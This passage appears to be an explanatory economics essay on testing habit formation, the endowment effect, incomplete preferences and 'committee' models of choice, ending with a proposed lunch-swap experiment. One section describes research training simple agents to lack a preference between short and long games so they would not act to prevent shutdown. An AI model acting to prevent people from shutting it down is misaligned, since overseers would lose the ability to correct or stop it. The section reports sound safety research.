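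Crawford applied the test to a panel of Spanish households. Adding habits considerably improved the model's fit to their purchases. Where the habit model still failed, modest allowances for differences in the prices and interest rates that households faced made it fit. This makes the failures less damaging, since survey prices may not be exactly what each family paid. It also means that researchers have to limit these allowances in advance, because unlimited allowances, like an unlimited memory, would let the model fit any purchases.

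An exact fit doesn't show that a household has habits. Crawford found that some households' purchases fit at least three different economic models. He also warns that adding up purchases over time can make spending look smoother than it was, and this smoothness can look like habit. For example, a family that decides what to buy each week might seem to have persistent tastes when its purchases are totaled by quarter.

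A fit also does not show that past consumption affects choices. Crawford and Polisson (2013), in *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability*, compare habit formation with a model in which people's enjoyment depends on what they expect to consume later. Unless researchers make assumptions about the form of utility, any finite record of prices, interest rates and purchases that fits one model also fits the other. A family that spends more on restaurants before an expensive holiday might be enjoying the anticipation, or its restaurant meals might be creating a taste for expensive holidays. Researchers would need other evidence to tell these apart, such as the effect of an unexpected cancellation.

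Stable differences between households can also look like habits. If one family likes wine and another doesn't, the first will buy more wine in every quarter, so past purchases will predict current ones even without influencing them. In *Consumption and Habits*, Carrasco, Labeaga and Lopez-Salido (2005) address this by following Spanish households for up to eight consecutive quarters, which lets them separate each household's lasting tastes from the effects of its recent consumption. With eight quarters, though, Crawford's test could never reject a habit model in which eight past quarters mattered.

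*Habit Formation in Consumer Preferences* (Dynan 2000) finds no evidence of habits in annual records of American households' spending on food. Dynan derived a formula relating the strength of habits to changes in spending, and the result held when she varied the specification. It doesn't directly contradict Crawford's, because his test didn't use a specific formula, and habits that fade within a few months might not show up in annual data.

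### Testing a committee on the same records

These studies compare one kind of utility function with another, and none includes a committee model, so how well targets or habits fit the data is not evidence for or against subagents. Many of the households presumably contain several adults, who might have to agree on what to buy, but the tests treat each household as a single consumer.

The records could still be useful for testing committees that are specified carefully enough. Suppose a cabdriver has one subagent that cares only about money and another that cares only about free time. Working longer on a given day is better for the first and worse for the second. If the committee can settle on any number of hours that isn't worse for both, it can explain every shift in Farber's data, but it can also explain every random record, so its score would be zero.

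Adding a status quo makes the model's predictions more specific. Suppose the status quo is the driver's average shift, say seven hours for $150, and either subagent can veto a change. On a good day, when he could earn more than $150 in seven hours, the money subagent won't accept less than $150 and the other won't accept more than seven hours. The driver may then stop early or earn more than usual, but he should never work longer than usual. This would help explain Camerer's finding without a target in anyone's utility function, and a single longer-than-usual shift on a good day would refute this version of the model.

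On a bad day, the driver can't earn $150 in seven hours. He has to work longer or accept less money, and either change makes one subagent worse off. The veto rule works only if the committee can keep what it has, so a researcher would need another rule for bad days.

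## Evidence from controlled experiments

A cabdriver sets his own usual hours, so his records can't show whether he keeps those hours because they are usual or because he likes them. An experimenter can tell these explanations apart by assigning people's starting points.

### Mugs and chocolate

In *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, Knetsch (1989) gave coffee mugs to a class of 76 students, had them fill in a short questionnaire, and then offered each a large Swiss chocolate bar in exchange for the mug. Another class of 87 started with the chocolate and could swap it for a mug. A third class of 55 started with nothing and chose one or the other.

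| Students started with | Ended with the mug | Ended with the chocolate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mug | 89% | 11% |
| Chocolate | 10% | 90% |
| Neither | 56% | 44% |

In one experiment, 89 percent of students in a class given mugs declined to trade them for chocolate bars, and 90 percent of students in a class given chocolate bars declined to trade them for mugs. Economists call this reluctance to trade the endowment effect. No student faced both offers, but if the classes had similar tastes, at least about 79 percent of students would have kept whichever item they were given.

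Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, tested whether students traded less than expected just because they found trading awkward. They first ran markets in tokens, which they would redeem for a different sum from each student. They then gave mugs, pens or binoculars to half the students and ran the same kind of market. Because the goods went out at random, about half the people who valued them most should have started without one, so about half the goods should have changed hands. Over four experiments, the students made 91 percent of the expected trades in tokens but only 31 percent in goods. The typical seller asked more than twice what the typical buyer offered, and the gap didn't shrink over four or five rounds.

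These results rule out a large fixed cost for every trade. In one set of sessions, a pair of students could gain only 50 cents between them by trading a token, and 21 of the 26 pairs still traded. For most pairs, then, any fixed cost was below 50 cents, which is too small to explain a gap of several dollars over a mug. But the results don't rule out a cost specific to giving up a mug, like the cost for changing toppings, because it wouldn't affect token trades.

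Kahneman and colleagues also included choosers, who started with nothing and said at each price whether they would rather have the mug or the money. A seller ends up with the same mug or the same money, but the median prices were very different:

| Experiment | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 77 students | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| 117 students, price tags left on the mugs | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

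Loss aversion offers a simple explanation. If losing a mug feels about twice as bad as gaining one feels good, and people don't think of the money they spend as a loss, sellers should ask about twice as much as choosers, and buyers should offer the same as choosers. The sellers' prices were 2.3 and 2.0 times the choosers' in the two experiments. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* and found that people weigh losses 1.955 times as heavily as gains on average. Buyers in the second experiment offered much less than choosers, which fits the explanation less well.

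A committee would also demand more to sell the mug than it would pay to buy it. It sells only at a price that satisfies the member who values the mug most, and buys only at a price that satisfies the member who values it least. To match the first experiment, the members of a two-person committee would have to value the mug at $7.12 and $2.87. The veto rule doesn't determine how the committee would choose between the mug and money, but if it gave both members' dollar values equal weight, it would value the mug at about $5.00, far more than the choosers' $3.12. It could match $3.12 by giving 94 percent of the weight to the member who values the mug less. In the second experiment, that weight would have to be 70 percent. The comparison is rough because the medians come from different people, but loss aversion needs less adjustment to fit them.

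### Procedures, practice and stakes

In 2005 and 2007, the economists Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler reported that the endowment effect disappears under certain changes to the experimental procedure. They suspected that earlier experiments had given people reasons unrelated to an item's value to keep it. For example, someone might take the item for a gift, or think the experimenter had chosen the better item for her.

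Brown, Morrison and colleagues (2015), in *Exchange asymmetry in experimental settings*, reviewed earlier work and ran 11 new experiments. Exchange asymmetry disappeared when they made the trade resemble a choice between two goods, but was otherwise robust. They also found that people can copy one another when they trade in public, which may explain some of the most extreme results. Knetsch's students, for example, had to hold up a colored sheet marked "trade" in front of their classmates.

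None of this counts against the committee model in particular. If a participant doesn't yet think of the mug as hers, she has no status quo to keep, so a committee and a person who dislikes change would both choose freely between the two goods.

The best evidence about how experimental procedures affect trading comes from outside the laboratory. Fehr, Fink and Jack (2020), in *Poor and Rational*, gave household items to 3,059 farming families in Zambia and later offered to swap them for items of similar value. Only 35 percent traded. The researchers randomly varied how they assigned the items, how long people held them, whether people expected a chance to trade, and the social cues they received. None of these significantly changed how often people traded.

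A low trading rate could also come from indifference. If 30 percent of people found the two items equally good and kept what they had, and the rest traded whenever they had the item they liked less, the trading rate would be 35 percent. But Fehr and colleagues also ran trades that involved cash, and found that people who started with an item valued it almost 50 percent more than people who started with money did, which indifference between the two items would not explain.

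The Zambian families traded more when the decision mattered more to them. Trading was 7 to 12 percentage points higher in the hungry season than at harvest, and about 18 points higher among families who hadn't recently received a loan of grain or cash. When the researchers offered items worth $14, more than a quarter of a typical family's monthly income, trading rose by about 10 points. Fehr and colleagues think people pay more attention when more is at stake.

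This is a problem for a pure veto model. If everything mattered ten times as much to David and John, John would still lose by swapping mushroom for anchovy, and he would still veto it. Loss aversion has the same problem, since multiplying every gain and loss by ten doesn't change which is bigger. A fixed reluctance to think about a trade, or to change what one has, is easier to overcome when the stakes are high. It also fits the token markets, because a token's value is printed on a form, so judging it takes no thought. The evidence isn't decisive, since a family that has just borrowed grain may want different things, and the $14 items may have been easier to rank.

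John List found in 2003 that the most experienced dealers at sports card shows didn't have the endowment effect. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”*, suggested that many people refuse to swap because they are unsure about trading itself rather than about which good they like. They made some participants trade away what they held in a series of exchanges, and the effect disappeared in a later test. Forced practice shouldn't remove a veto that comes from a subagent's tastes. A defender of the committee explanation could reply that one subagent was afraid of being cheated, but would have to specify this before the practice.

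### Telling people about the trade in advance

Kőszegi and Rabin's model predicts that people who know about a riskless choice in advance will pick whichever option they enjoy more, whereas David and John would still refuse to swap. *The Endowment Effect in the General Population* (Fehr and Kübler, 2022) came close to testing this in a representative survey of German households. Interviewers gave each household either a towel or a notebook with a pen, and offered a swap at the end of the interview. They told 1,396 respondents about the swap when they handed over the item, and told another 1,411 only at the end.

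Overall, 32 percent traded, and advance notice made almost no difference. Of the people who started with the towel, 38 percent traded it, as did 28 percent of those who started with the notebook. By the same reasoning as for Knetsch's students, at least 34 percent of respondents would have kept whichever item they started with.

This result fits the committee model but not the simplest version of Kőszegi and Rabin's model. However, a person with a fixed disutility from switching would also ignore the advance notice. Fehr and Kübler also suggest that people may start expecting to keep an item as soon as they receive it, even if they hear about the swap immediately afterward. In a better test, experimenters would announce the swap before handing out any items.

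The survey also casts doubt on the loss aversion explanation of the mug prices. Respondents who turned down gambles because of possible losses were no more likely than others to keep their towel or notebook. But other studies have found mixed results, and a person might hate losing objects without minding the loss of money.

The endowment effect still appears in replications. In a plan for further classroom experiments, Kurt, Livingston and Young (2025) report interim results from five repetitions of the 1990 mug experiment, in classes of about 20 to 34 students. The results best support a gap of about 0.61 standard deviations between sellers' and buyers' valuations.

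Assigning goods at random shows that the starting point causes the difference in choices. It doesn't show why, because vetoes, loss aversion and switching costs all make choices depend on the starting point. To support the committee explanation, experimenters also have to find options that people can't rank.

### Letting people decline to choose

To look for gaps in people's preferences, Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer ran an experiment in 2006 in which participants could pay a small amount to postpone a choice involving risk. Someone who found two options equally good would have no reason to pay, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that people's preferences were significantly incomplete. But a person might also pay because she has a complete ranking but needs time to work it out, or because she expects her tastes to change.

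*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes et al., 2022) compared people who had to choose from every menu of goods with people who could defer. Most of those who deferred departed from utility maximization mainly by deferring, not by choosing inconsistently. For most of them, the standard model fitted less well than a model with incomplete preferences, in which a person takes an option only if she can rank it at least as high as everything else on the menu, and otherwise defers.

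This model differs from the veto rule. If David and John had no pizza and could have mushroom or anchovy, the model would have them defer and go hungry. Under the veto rule they would take one of the two, since both men like either better than nothing. So deferral can be evidence for incomplete preferences without being evidence for a committee with vetoes. Costa-Gomes and colleagues also found some signs that people who had to choose learned their own preferences during the experiment, so the gaps in their preferences may have been temporary.

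Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, let people choose between a bet with known odds and one with unknown odds, or leave the choice to chance. Someone who thinks the unknown odds are as good as a 45 percent chance of the same prize should take the known odds when they are above 45 percent and the unknown odds when the known odds are below 45 percent. She should leave the choice to chance only when the known odds are 45 percent. If she thinks the unknown odds could be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent and can't narrow them down, she might leave the choice to chance whenever the known odds are in that range.

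In one experiment, about half the participants made choices that were inconsistent with having complete preferences that satisfy Certainty Independence. This condition says that mixing two bets in the same proportion with the same sure thing never changes which is better. The choices don't by themselves establish that preferences are incomplete, because a person with a complete ranking could make them if she violated Certainty Independence, for example because she likes to hedge by tossing a coin.

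Cettolin and Riedl found that choice mistakes, probability weighting and intransitive indifference (as with the cups of coffee) couldn't explain the pattern. An earlier version of their paper also excludes regret aversion. Intransitive indifference is the most important of these to exclude here, because it makes a single scale with a threshold look like a committee.

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let participants say that they couldn't rank two monetary gambles. Payments depended on preferences estimated from the participants' answers, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. About 40 percent reported some incompleteness, but infrequently. Incompleteness was about as common among people with precise beliefs about the odds as among people with vague ones, which suggests that it came more from their tastes than from their beliefs. If each person is modeled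 as a committee, the members seem to disagree about what they want rather than about the odds.

Indifference is also common. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 participants pick as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most participants came close to maximizing a utility function, and most of those were indifferent between the goods in more than three pairs. An experimenter who made them choose one item each time might have mistaken their arbitrary choices for inconsistency, or their ties for vetoes if she had asked them to swap.

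Depending on the task, the share of participants who showed incomplete preferences ranged from a minority, who did so only in occasional answers, to about half. None of the experiments gave the same person each option in turn as a starting point and measured the bonuses she needed to swap, though the committee model makes its sharpest predictions about those bonuses.

### Agents trained on a known reward

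An experimenter can specify the reward that trains an artificial agent, but she has to guess what function, if any, a person is maximizing. In 2024, Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on a small grid, where they could press a button to make the game last longer. Thornley wanted agents that lack a preference between short and long games, because such an agent wouldn't go out of its way to prevent people from shutting it down.

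Each agent played a series of games. Its reward for each game depended on what share it collected of the coins available in a game of that length, and was smaller if it had already played games of the same length in that series. The agents learned to collect coins efficiently and to choose the length more or less at random.

A simplified series of two games shows why. Suppose collecting all the coins earns 1 in the first game. In the second, it earns 1.1 if the game's length differs from the first game's and 0.9 if it is the same. The agent can't remember the first game, so it has to follow the same rule in both. If it always plays long games, it earns 1.9 in total. If it tosses a fair coin to choose each length, it has an even chance of playing two different lengths and expects to earn 2. Any other odds give a lower expected total. An agent with a memory would switch lengths and earn 2.1.

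The agent earns a share of what is available, so doubling the value of every coin in the long games wouldn't change these rewards. This reward therefore trains an agent to ignore a bonus for one length, as in the sweetening test, and still to collect as many coins as it can once it has picked a length. A single reward that depends on history produced this behavior, though an observer who saw only the agent's choices might decide that it contained two subagents, one for each length. The researchers wrote the reward down before the agent had made any choices, so it wasn't invented afterwards to fit them.

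The reward explains the training but doesn't necessarily describe what is inside the agent. This agent can't see how often it has chosen each length, so it can't be calculating its reward and maximizing it as it plays. It may have only a tendency to go each way half the time. Knowing the reward does show, however, that the lack of preference need not have come from two competing goals.

Researchers can also use a known reward to check the tests themselves. One researcher could train some networks to follow David and John's veto rule and others to maximize a single utility with a penalty for changing toppings, then show a second researcher only their choices. If the second researcher can't tell which network is which, she shouldn't trust the same test on people. She could also restore a network to the same state before each offer, so that no offer affects the next. Language models are harder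 to test this way because their training text includes accounts of the mug experiments, so a model that keeps its mug might only be imitating the students.

### A test with three lunches

The following new experiment uses the size of the bonuses to compare a committee of two with a single person who faces a fixed cost for changing what she has.

Each participant comes for lunch on three days, a week apart. She starts with pizza on one day, curry on another and salad on the third, in a random order. Each day she states the smallest bonus she would accept to swap her lunch for each of the other two, which can be negative if she would pay to swap. The experimenter picks one of the two swaps and a bonus at random, and makes the swap if the bonus is at least the figure she stated for it. She can't gain by misstating her figure, because it doesn't affect the size of the bonus. By the end of the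 third day she has given six figures, one for each direction of swap between each pair of lunches.

If she is a single person with utility u, measured in dollars, and a cost c for changing lunches, the bonus she needs to go from x to y is

u(x) − u(y) + c.

The bonus for going back is u(y) − u(x) + c, so the two bonuses add up to 2c. This total should be the same for all three pairs.

If she is a committee, the bonus must make up for the larger of the two members' losses. Let d(x) be how many dollars more the first member would give for x than the second would. The bonuses for going from x to y and back then add up to the difference between d(x) and d(y). This places the three lunches along a line, with each total as the distance between two of them, so the largest total must equal the sum of the other two. The three totals can't all be equal, as the single person's must be, unless they are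 all zero.

For example, suppose she needs $1 to go from pizza to curry and $3 to go back, and also $1 to go from curry to salad and $3 to go back. Both totals are $4, so both models fit so far. They make different predictions about pizza and salad:

| Model | Pizza to salad | Salad to pizza | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single person with a fixed cost | $0 | $4 | $4 |
| Committee, if the same member objects to pizza-to-curry and curry-to-salad | $2 | $6 | $8 |
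| Committee, if different members object to them | −$2 | $2 | $0 |

The experimenter should keep the answers about pizza and salad sealed until a program has calculated these predictions from the other four figures. The committee model has two chances to be right and the single-person model has only one, so the scoring must correct for this difference, as Blow and Crawford's score does for cabdrivers.

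People's answers also vary from day to day. The experimenter could measure this variation by adding a fourth lunch that repeats one of the first three. If a participant's answers to the same question typically differ by $2, the experimenter can't use them to distinguish predictions that are only $2 apart, and would need more lunches.

Two control groups would show whether the test works. In one, two people share a lunch and each has a veto. Each privately states the bonus he would need to agree, and the experimenter uses the higher figure and pays any bonus to both. In the other, individuals trade tokens with printed values and pay a fixed fee each time they change color. The test should classify the pairs as committees and the token traders as single people with a fixed cost.

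Both explanations must be restricted before the first lunch. The committee can have only two members, because with three, all the totals could be equal. If each of three members values a different lunch at $1 more than the other lunches, every swap requires a $1 bonus and every total is $2. For a similar reason, the single person can have only one cost.

A defender of the unified model who prefers loss aversion can write that down instead. Suppose gaining lunch x is worth g(x) dollars and losing it costs λ times as much, with λ greater than 1. The bonuses for going from x to y and back then add up to

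(λ − 1) × [g(x) + g(y)].

If the three lunches are worth about the same to her, the three totals should be nearly equal, as with a fixed cost. Whatever the lunches are worth, the largest total must be smaller than the sum of the other two, because that sum counts one lunch twice and the others once each. With a committee of two, the largest total must equal that sum, so the same six figures can also test the committee explanation against loss aversion.
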